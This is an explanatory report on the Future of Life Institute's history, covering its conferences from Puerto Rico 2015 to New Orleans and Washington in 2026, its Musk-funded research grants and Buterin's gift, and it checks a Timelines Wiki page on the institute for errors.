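# The Future of Life Institute's conferences, grants and open letters, and their record on the Timelines Wiki

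## The institute, the wiki page and how reliable the page is

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It focuses on advanced artificial intelligence but also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. They came together over existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. FLI has worked on it mainly through private conferences, research grants and open letters.

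The institute's first public event was a panel at MIT in May 2014, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". The actor Alan Alda moderated, and the panellists were the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the economist Andrew McAfee, the physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and Tallinn. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also helped to found, reported on the launch the following week. It quoted FLI's original mission statement, which included both safeguarding life and "developing optimistic visions of the future". CSER also reported that the panel discussed personal genetics, artificial intelligence and how scientists can argue for safe technological progress.

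All five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sit on its board. FLI's *Our people* lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair. An FLI job advertisement names Tegmark as president, so the title seems to have changed hands. FLI has its headquarters in Campbell, California, and offices in Washington, Brussels and London. Its endowment was $665.8 million in 2021, which is large for an organisation of this kind.

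### The Timelines Wiki and its contributors

The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* is a convenient list of what FLI has done. The wiki is Issa Rice's site of dated histories, on subjects from AI safety organisations to mobile telephony and food in India. Much of its funding comes from Vipul Naik, who has paid freelancers to write online reference material since 2015. In *Contract work*, Naik put the total he had paid by December 2021 at about $175,000, for work on this and many other sites, and named Rice and Sebastian Sanchez as the main active workers. He adds that Sanchez, a freelancer in Argentina, moved from Wikipedia articles to timelines on diseases and global health. Naik's contract work portal itemises $5,848.75 for Rice's tasks on the Timelines Wiki between 2017 and 2024.

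Naik also reviews the work. A contributor's to-do list on the Timelines Wiki, from around 2019, includes topics awaiting approval and drafts returned with comments. One draft, a history of WikiLeaks, listed the Thai government as blocking the site in both August and November 2010. The reviewer asked whether this had happened twice or one date was wrong. The contributor checked and found that the November date was wrong.

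It is harder to establish who wrote the FLI page. Some pages on the site credit their writer. *Timeline of Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, for example, ends with a note that names Rice as author of the initial version and points to funding information. The FLI page has no such note. The payment records are slight evidence against Rice's authorship, since they show nothing for creating timeline pages in 2023, 2024 or 2025, but people also write wiki pages unpaid, and other workers have their own accounts. The FLI page shares a template with at least one other page on the Timelines Wiki. The sample questions at the top of *Timeline of Center for Security and Emerging Technology* match those on the FLI page almost word for word, apart from the organisation's name.

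The page's style may be a better clue than the money. In December 2024 Naik, under the user name Vipul, reviewed another contributor's additions to the timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation. Vipul (2024), in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, found much of the detail "a bit LLM-y" (like ChatGPT's output), with a "triumphalist PR tone". Naik also asked for more follow-up on how new initiatives turned out. The review was of the MIRI page, but both complaints fit the FLI page well. In one row FLI's proposals "significantly shape" an international declaration, in another a vote is "a pivotal step", and hardly any row follows an initiative past its launch. This doesn't prove that a language model wrote the page, but it is a reason to check it more carefully than a dry list of dates.

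### What is on the page

The page opens with two "big picture" periods, 2014–2020 for the founding years and 2020–2024 for global advocacy. It then lists inclusion criteria for seventeen types of event, from "Founding" to "Summit Participation", followed by the timeline itself, which has 50 dated entries. It ends with a count of the items on Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, that contain the phrase "Future of Life Institute". The figures are as of 16 November 2024.

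| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 111 | 196 | 286 | 446 | 539 | 587 | 521 | 511 | 1,150 |

Mentions grew fivefold between 2015 and 2020, fell by 13% over the next two years and then more than doubled in 2023. The most obvious explanation for the jump is FLI's letter calling for a pause in AI development, published in March 2023, but far more people were also writing about AI that year, the first full year of ChatGPT, which could also have raised the count. The table can't separate the two effects because it has no baseline, such as the number of all papers on AI or mentions of a comparable institute.

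A phrase count also gives equal weight to a paper that attacks the letter, one that endorses it and one that acknowledges a grant from FLI. Some of the growth after 2015 could therefore be acknowledgements in papers that FLI funded. The counts are decent evidence that academics came across FLI's name more often, but they are no evidence about whether FLI changed anyone's mind or any policy.

### Signs of trouble within the page

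All 55 references on the page have the same retrieval date, 16 November 2024. The last entry in the timeline is an FLI launch in December 2024, at least two weeks after its source was supposedly retrieved. FLI might have announced the launch in advance, or an editor might have added the row later and copied the date from the row above. Either way, the retrieval date is not good evidence that somebody opened a source on that day and found the event in it.

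A January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico and a March 2019 campaign about deepfakes each appear twice, first in a short version and then in a longer one. The 2019 rows run January, March, January, February, March, so it looks as if someone pasted a fuller draft of the year below a shorter one and never removed the original. Without the duplicates, there are 48 distinct events. The same kind of slip was caught in the review of the WikiLeaks timeline, but nobody seems to have caught it here.

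The precision of the dates varies suspiciously. Half of the 50 entries give a day and the rest give only a month. Nine of the eleven entries for 2014 to 2016 give a day, but only one of the twelve for 2020 to 2022 does, and that date is wrong. Anyone working from dated announcements would normally have the day, so the 2020 to 2022 entries probably rest on weaker sources. The references also suggest weak sourcing, because titles like "FLI White Papers" and "FLI Policy Briefs" refer to whole collections, and a reader who wants to verify a particular white paper still has to find it.

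The page does not follow its own criteria very closely either. The criteria call for all awards that FLI has given, but the timeline lists only one. FLI has presented its Future of Life Award every year since 2017 to people whose great services to humanity had gone largely unrecognised, and according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, sixteen people had received it by 2022. The early winners included Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, neither of whom is on the page. The criteria also cover video releases, but the timeline includes none, even though the page's "big picture" summary names *Slaughterbots*, FLI's 2017 film about autonomous weapons, as influential. Seven types of event in the timeline, including "Partnership" and "Public Outreach", have no criterion.

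### Checking entries against other records

The page's internal oddities show carelessness, but a careless page can still be right about most things. Comparing each entry with a primary document is a better test. A primary document here means a page or paper from the organization that acted, or a record made at the time. This section checks the entries on the founding, books, awards, reports and partnerships. The entries on conferences, grants and letters also have errors and gaps.

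The evidence supports the founding entry. CSER's report from the time mentions five founding members, and the five people named on the wiki page are the five on FLI's board. The report also supports the entry on the launch panel, but it shows no date, so the wiki page is the only source for 24 May. CSER also described a broader discussion than the wiki, which says the panel centred on existential risks. The entries on the European Union's AI Act are broadly right. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) claims a share in shaping the law through years of policy work, though this is FLI's own estimate of its influence. The wiki's phrase for 2023, "collaborates with the European Union", is an odd description of lobbying.

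The wiki dates Matthew Meselson's award to 18 November 2019. Meselson is a biologist who campaigned for the treaty that bans biological weapons. The EA Forum also gives 2019 but no day or month, so the exact date is unsupported.

The wiki dates the publication of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* to 22 November 2020, but Knopf published it in August 2017. This error matters a little more than a wrong date usually does, because it moves the book out of the year of FLI's Asilomar conference and into the page's second period, where it looks like a product of the later advocacy. The book exists and Tegmark wrote it, so the entry belongs with those that are wrong in a detail.

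The December 2024 entry has a bigger error. According to the wiki, FLI launched a "Global AI Safety Index", an annual report on how well nations are adopting ethical AI practices. FLI did launch an index that year, which its annual report calls the "inaugural AI Safety Index", but it grades companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Investigator*, the job advertisement mentioned earlier, describes the index as semiannual and presents the work alongside investigations of corporate safety practices. The investigator is to document what the most powerful AI companies do, explain incidents to the public and so help FLI to "incentivise a race to the top on safety". Comparing companies publicly gives those with poor grades a reason to catch up with their rivals. The annual report also mentions the index together with the inadequacy of voluntary industry commitments, which is consistent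 with a focus on companies. Someone who trusted the wiki would look for a ranking of countries and misunderstand whom FLI was trying to pressure.

The simpler explanation is that whoever wrote the row roughly knew the project's name and guessed at its contents, but FLI could conceivably have planned a second index, of nations, and the writer could have seen an early notice of it.

Two partnerships remain unchecked. According to the wiki, FLI announced in October 2019 a partnership with "major AI labs, including OpenAI and DeepMind" on shared safety protocols, and in October 2022 it founded an "AI Safety Consortium" with unnamed global technology companies. The first would be a notable event in the history of the field if it happened as described, and there should be some record of it at OpenAI and DeepMind as well as at FLI. The consortium should have a list of members. Several reports and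 campaigns are also unchecked, including "AI Policy: Global Perspectives" (2020), "State of AI Safety 2022" and the "AI Accountability Network" (2023). Each should exist as a document or a website with FLI's name on it. Even if a search finds nothing, an entry could still be true, because organisations rename projects, rebuild their websites and let old pages lapse.

### The page beside the "Timeline of AI safety"

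The Timelines Wiki also has a much longer history of the whole field, *Timeline of AI safety*, whose authorship is clear. Rice wrote it in 2017, and Rice's Alignment Forum post of the same name credits Naik with most of the updates since. It also describes its limits more openly. On the wiki page, Rice (2017) warns that focused coverage stops at November 2022 and that later events may be missing. According to the inclusion criteria, some grants are absent because they were small or because nobody has added them yet.

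Its year-by-year highlights include FLI's founding in 2014, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter on AI in 2015, the Asilomar conference in 2017 and the pause letter in 2023. For 2018 to 2022 they do not mention FLI by name, although the 2018 highlights include the launch of the AI Alignment Podcast, which FLI produced. This does not mean the two pages contradict each other, since a page about one organisation should include smaller events that the highlights of a whole field leave out. But 26 of the 50 entries on the FLI page fall in those five years, for which the highlights of the better-documented page offer little corroboration. Those are also the years with the vague dates, the duplicates and the unchecked partnerships.

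The broader timeline also includes bad news. Its highlights cover the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been funding AI safety work, and Mark Zuckerberg's dismissive comments about AI safety. The FLI page, by contrast, has no entry in which a critic objects to FLI or an FLI project fails.

The FLI page is best used as a list of things to look up. Its names and years are a reasonable starting point for a search, especially up to 2017, but its exact dates need a second source and its remarks about influence are best ignored. An entry that gives a day, names another organisation and cites a particular document is usually quick to verify. The entry for the 2022 consortium gives only a month, doesn't name the partners, and cites a reference with the same title as the project. It shouldn't be cited until at least one of the partners has been identified.

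## The conferences, from Puerto Rico in 2015 to New Orleans in 2026

FLI's big conferences are among the easier entries on the wiki page to check, because FLI published programmes, participants or results for most of them. FLI picks the guests, keeps the press out, lets people talk for a few days and usually publishes a statement afterwards that others can sign. According to FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles*, the meetings are "invite-only" and are meant to help AI experts think and coordinate better. That was a fair description until 2019, but in 2026 FLI held a conference to which it invited nobody from the AI industry.

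### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and CSER funded it and helped organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the caption to the group photograph. The guests from industry included all three founders of DeepMind (the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier), Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and Elon Musk. The academics included the AI researcher Richard Sutton, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robin Hanson, the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A few guests were still students. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, now prominent AI safety researchers, as PhD candidates.

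FLI was ten months old and had little standing of its own, so it relied on the reputations of its scientific organising committee. Four of the eleven members were from Google or DeepMind and one was from Microsoft. Two members, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had written the field's standard textbook. A sceptical researcher presumably found it easier to accept an invitation from them than from a new nonprofit.

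The programme opened with a review talk on each of four themes: law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session of a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. The economics session was about how to gain from AI without hurting workers. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and two others spoke about routes to human-level AI, while questions about ethics and machines' goals were left until four o'clock. The afternoon session was on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than humans. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks. The panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had been warning about this for years, and DeepMind's Shane Legg.

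Monday's session on law was more practical. According to its programme note, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual US road deaths, the carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. Both full days also included more than two hours for "free play" and small-group discussion on the beach.

FLI barred the media and applied what it called "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it, but under FLI's version nobody could share another person's statements without permission. FLI did publish the list of participants, and most speakers posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). The rule let Google's chief lawyer discuss liability, and a DeepMind founder discuss the arrival of human-level AI, without worrying about headlines. It also left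 outsiders with no record of the discussions, so every account of what they changed comes from an attendee or someone who heard it from one.

The most careful of these accounts comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that attended the conference and then co-funded FLI's 2015 research grants. Explaining a further $100,000 grant for FLI's work in 2016, it wrote that the conference attracted prominent people with no previous record of interest in AI safety and "seemed to lead many of those individuals to take ...". This is a funder's impression, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication. But Open Philanthropy also expressed doubts in the same text about FLI's news operation and its campaign against nuclear weapons.

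Nate Soares of MIRI went further, according to the Timelines Wiki, and later described the conference as a turning point, the start of serious academic attention to AI risks. The wiki cites another of its own pages for this, so the remark is second-hand. Soares also attended the conference and worked for an organisation that had long wanted such attention. "Start" is too strong, because two members of the organising committee, Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, had already co-chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the main American association of AI researchers. More plausibly, the conference made an existing minority interest respectable.

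The Puerto Rico conference led to an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, and it helped FLI raise the money from Musk for its first research grants.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI planned its next conference for 2016, at a cost of at least $150,000, and told Open Philanthropy that it expected to find the money elsewhere. The conference took place from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California. More than 100 people attended. CSER (2017) called it a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, and all three of CSER's founders gave talks or joined panels.

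This time FLI wanted to find out whether people in AI had a shared vision for the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) sets out the procedure:

1. Before the conference, FLI read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. It looked for overlaps, simplified where it could and turned the list into draft principles.
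3. It surveyed the people who were due to attend, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles in detail. They added new ones, reworded others and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same principle.
5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

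Twenty-three principles met the 90% threshold. In a group of 100, eleven people can block a principle, so the threshold favours statements that hardly anyone objects to. Unfortunately, FLI's account leaves out the principles that failed and the votes they got, which would show where the field disagreed.

Some of the surviving principles are short and concrete, such as "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," while others are more abstract. The value alignment principle is that highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "can be assured to align with human values". The "capability caution" principle is that people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". FLI published the list as an open letter, and 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people have signed it. The signatories include Sam Altman,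 Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who now lead rival AI companies.

Some signatories did not fully agree with every principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the capability caution principle made scientific sense but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the value-alignment principle to cover systems that work closely with people, as well as autonomous ones. FLI itself published all three comments and presented them as the start of a discussion.

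Weld and Yampolskiy signed the same sentence and drew nearly opposite conclusions from it, which is good evidence for the complaint that the wording is vague. A sentence that allows this won't settle many practical questions. The defence is that looser wording lets people who disagree about the future sign the same list, and that later rules can be more specific. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the loose wording makes the number of signatures a poor measure of consensus.

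FLI's choice of guests is also open to criticism. About a hundred people, all invited by one organisation, wrote principles meant to benefit everyone. Thousands of outsiders signed afterwards, but they could only accept or reject the finished text. FLI would reply that experts from industry and academia understand each other better after meeting in person, and that a meeting open to everybody could hardly have voted on competing drafts line by line. Still, its own staff later shared part of the worry, as the New Orleans conference shows.

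FLI's principles were also not enforced. One asks AI developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, but a company that ignores it loses nothing except perhaps some reputation. By contrast, the year after biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that researchers had to follow if they wanted its money. No funder or regulator did the same for FLI's principles. FLI calls them formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance, and they may have influenced the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, but such influence is hard to trace.

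The principles came closest to law in California, where the state legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 30 August 2018. The resolution expressed support for the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both houses and does not go to the governor for signature. This one imposed no duties on companies or state agencies and set no penalties. The wiki has the date right, but its claim that the legislature was "incorporating ethical AI considerations into state-level policymaking" suggests a legal effect that the resolution did not have.

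### Puerto Rico again, January 2019

FLI returned to Puerto Rico two years later for Beneficial AGI 2019. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. The conference addressed long-term questions about how to make such systems good for humanity. According to the wiki, it ran from 2 to 7 January, with Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as keynote speakers. FLI's own events list gives the end date as 7 April, which must be an error for 7 January, because the conference would otherwise have lasted three months. Unlike the two earlier meetings, it did not produce a well-known public statement, and it has had much less influence.

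### New Orleans, January 2026

FLI's next big conference, seven years later, had a very different guest list. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that about 90 people met in a New Orleans Marriott, and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump. Parents' groups, civil liberties organisations and AI safety nonprofits also took part. The Chatham House Rule applied again, but this time FLI kept the list of attendees private.

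Nguyen puts the meeting in "early January", but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the statement that came out of it, gives the dates as 26–28 January. This report uses FLI's dates because FLI organised the event.

Anthony Aguirre opened the conference by asking for a declaration of shared principles before everyone went home. Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account for an interfaith organisation, describes discussions of whether AI will concentrate wealth and power, what it will do to human dignity, and whether it will erode people's freedom and privacy. These questions correspond closely to three of the declaration's five headings. To prepare for the conference, Max Tegmark had spent months talking to possible allies, and FLI had held a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft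 the declaration but could not attend.

Every position in the declaration had the approval of at least 94% of attendees, which exceeds the Asilomar threshold. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly people agreed. The coalition is strikingly broad, but the figure somewhat overstates its breadth. The guests disagreed about party politics, but FLI had chosen them for a meeting on a different subject. Nobody from an AI company attended, so the people most likely to vote against limits on AI companies were absent.

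Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that keeping the industry out was "a very deliberate design choice". Javorsky had noticed that corporate interests dominated the conversation at other events because of their size and money. This is close to the complaint about invited insiders at Asilomar, but this time it came from inside FLI. Aguirre's explanation was that, since 2017, former colleagues had become heads of large corporations competing to build AGI first, and the US government had chosen to back them rather than restrain them.

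So FLI looked for other sources of pressure. In 2015 it made sense to persuade a few dozen researchers and executives, since they would decide how AI developed and many had not made up their minds. By 2026 the leading companies knew FLI's arguments well. Unions and churches have members who vote, and a lawmaker who can ignore one teachers' union may find it harder to ignore several unions, evangelical leaders and conservative commentators at once. Weingarten made roughly this argument to Nguyen. Religious groups also have the trust of their congregations, although Richardson reported that participants in New Orleans said many feel unprepared to deal with AI. But none of these groups trains AI models, and FLI gave up some direct contact with developers for influence that works only if politicians respond.

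### The Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026

FLI tested that approach in public on Tuesday 15 September 2026, when it hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Unlike the conferences, the all-day event had open speeches, press coverage and an audience of several hundred. FLI already had its declaration. It now wanted to get Congress to move faster on AI, as NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) explained.

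Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, announced speakers including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was there to argue for child protection. The industry's representative was Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the November midterm elections. FLI could not campaign for candidates because US tax law forbids charities to do so.

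Most of the attention went to Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Both wanted stronger oversight, but they had different plans. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and called for executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, which might make a treaty harder to reach.

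Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Her endorsement is hard to credit to the Assembly, because leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown the weekend before and AI was getting heavy news coverage. Opponents of a pause had mostly kept their positions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just ruled out a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and Trump had called the industry's warnings exaggerated.

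### Errors in the wiki's conference entries

The wiki page stops in 2024, so its omission of the 2026 New Orleans conference is not an error. Its entries for 2015 and 2017 give the correct dates and places for the main conferences. Most of its problems are in its coverage of smaller and later events.

| Event on the wiki page | What is wrong or unconfirmed |
|---|---|
| Workshop on interpretable machine learning at NIPS, Montreal, December 2016 | NIPS, the big machine learning conference, met in Barcelona that year |
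| Beneficial AGI, Puerto Rico, January 2019 | Duplicate entry |
| "AI for Good", Geneva, 3 April 2019 | The summit took place on 28–31 May; FLI's role as co-host is unconfirmed |
| "Global AI Safety Summit", October 2020 | Unconfirmed; no day, venue or participants |
| "International Conference on AI and Human Values", July 2022 | Unconfirmed; no day, venue or participants |

The Montreal mistake probably arose because NIPS had met there the year before, in 2015, when FLI co-sponsored a symposium. The wiki also leaves out the Augmented Intelligence Summit, which FLI held in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019, although the wiki's criteria call for all conferences that FLI organised or hosted.

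The 2020 and 2022 entries are more doubtful, because lists of FLI's main conferences include none between 2019 and 2026. A global summit in October 2020, during the pandemic, would almost certainly have been online, and online events tend to leave recordings and speaker pages. FLI may have held a smaller meeting that the writer exaggerated or misnamed, but neither event belongs in a history of FLI until someone finds a programme or a participant.

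## The research grants and where the money came from

FLI made its first research grants in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money. That January, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) announced the pledge on 15 January and expected most of it to go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI set aside $6 million for a first request for proposals (RFP), a public call for grant applications. According to Open Philanthropy, this was the first funding explicitly meant to draw mainstream academics into AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what people want.

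### How the 2015 competition worked

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report. Expert reviewers chose finalists from the first-round proposals, and a panel met in late June to decide which to fund. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, about one for every eight applicants. Open Philanthropy had followed the process closely and concluded around May that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. It added $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

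FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. For example, if the panel had spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects and $1.5 million on three-year projects, the three-year projects would have needed only $1.5 million in each later year, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy therefore helped FLI rework about ten budgets, stretching some of them over three years, and Open Philanthropy's own money made it easier to fund short projects. FLI also had to issue its multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for grantees to plan research and hire people.

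FLI limited overhead to 15%. Overhead is what a university charges a grant for buildings, administration and other shared costs, and American research universities often charge the federal government more than 50% of a project's direct costs. A professor might therefore need special permission to accept FLI's money, and some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate for it. The limit directed more of the money to research, but it probably favoured people at small nonprofits or at universities willing to absorb a loss.

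FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because a long proposal was a lot of work for a small grant. They stayed, but others with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why, but it guessed that the pressure on budgets might have been one reason and might also help explain why there was so little on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI.

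The published list partly supports the guess. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks, and it belongs to a $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Five awards were within 2% of $100,000, which suggests that some applicants took the advice, although 24 were larger. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning projects was the programme's most serious gap.

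### Who got the money

| Recipient | Project | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | Strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 |
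| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI human values through concept learning | $20,000 |

The projects had little in common beyond their general purpose. Christiano wanted an AI system to act as its operator would have directed, without the operator supervising every decision. Owain Evans of Oxford worked on inferring people's values from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always choose well, so they could wrongly infer from a procrastinator's habits that the person wanted to procrastinate. AI Impacts tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, partly by comparing the computing power of brains and supercomputers. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work deserve funding first.

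Bostrom's centre, a joint Oxford-Cambridge project on AI policy, received 22% of the money. That left $5.2 million for the other 36 awards, an average of about $145,000 each. This would have been about $48,000 a year if every project had run for three years, but some were shorter. Open Philanthropy put the average for many of the three-year projects at around $60,000 a year, which it noted was less than the cost of one graduate student.

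Some of the winners already had ties to FLI. Russell and Bart Selman, who received $24,950, had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Bostrom had spoken there. Such ties were hard to avoid in a small field. Open Philanthropy, which attended the panel's final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality. Outsiders can't check this, because the rejected proposals are confidential.

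FLI has published several totals for the programme. Its announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, puts the awards at "about $7 million". The $11 million in the title combines Musk's full pledge with Open Philanthropy's contribution. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. FLI probably reported the available budget of $7,186,000 instead. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave $6.5 million, which may be what FLI finally paid, since later instalments depended on progress.

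### What the 2015 grants produced

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after the projects had been running for a year and a half. By then FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These numbers show that the grantees were active, but attending a workshop is a low bar. Open Philanthropy also sorted many of the projects by how useful they seemed and whether they needed the RFP:

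- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened without the RFP.
- Six were on policy and strategy. Some of these would probably have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have funded them directly.
- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.
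- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme. Open Philanthropy later funded both.

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its judgments because it had not studied the projects in depth, and it named few projects so that its rough impressions would not damage reputations.

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Four of the ten won grants, four were rejected, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei's support, so it took much of the credit for the four grants.

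About eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. This is mild evidence that FLI had more good applicants than money, although the grantees wrote the reports themselves. FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants.

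Afterward, Open Philanthropy was more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety. A paper from such a project would still count among the 43, even if the grant had not changed the research.

Measuring what the grants changed would require comparing the winners with similar researchers who didn't get the money, such as the finalists who narrowly missed out. If those finalists had gone on to write as much about safety as the winners, the grants would look much less important. Open Philanthropy made no such comparison in its review, and interest in AI safety was growing for other reasons at the same time. The reviewers were also close to the programme. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgments, had helped FLI run the RFP before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI staff read the review before publication.

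The most important effect may have been on other funders. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell while it was preparing a call for proposals, and he argued for including language similar to FLI's. But the NSF contacted him partly because of the January 2015 open letter, and Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether FLI's RFP had played any part.

### The rest of Musk's money

FLI had planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million on whichever areas looked most promising, and it chose artificial general intelligence for its second round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) kept the 15% limit on overhead but listed expected awards of $50,000 to $400,000. It also ruled out relabelled research, which it called "fishing for money", and said FLI would not renew any such grant made by mistake.

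Competition was stiffer than in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million in total, and ten of them shared $2 million. The largest awards, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance and Marcus Hutter's formal study of how to control a universal AI. Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon won grants for the second time.

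Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirmed that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million. The two rounds total $8 million, and no public source clearly explains what happened to the other $2 million. FLI's tax filings don't resolve this, because FLI directed grants through a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity that makes payments on FLI's advice. In 2015, for example, FLI reported spending $2.9 million, but ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of tax filings, shows expenses of only $1.7 million. The fund may have paid the difference directly. The other $2 million could have gone to later projects in the same way, or Musk may never have paid it.

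### Vitalik Buterin's gift

FLI was still a small organisation in 2020, with expenses of less than $500,000. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a coin that began more or less as a joke. InfluenceWatch puts the gift at $665.8 million, the same figure that sources give for FLI's endowment that year. This was the coins' value on paper, and FLI could not have sold them all at that price.

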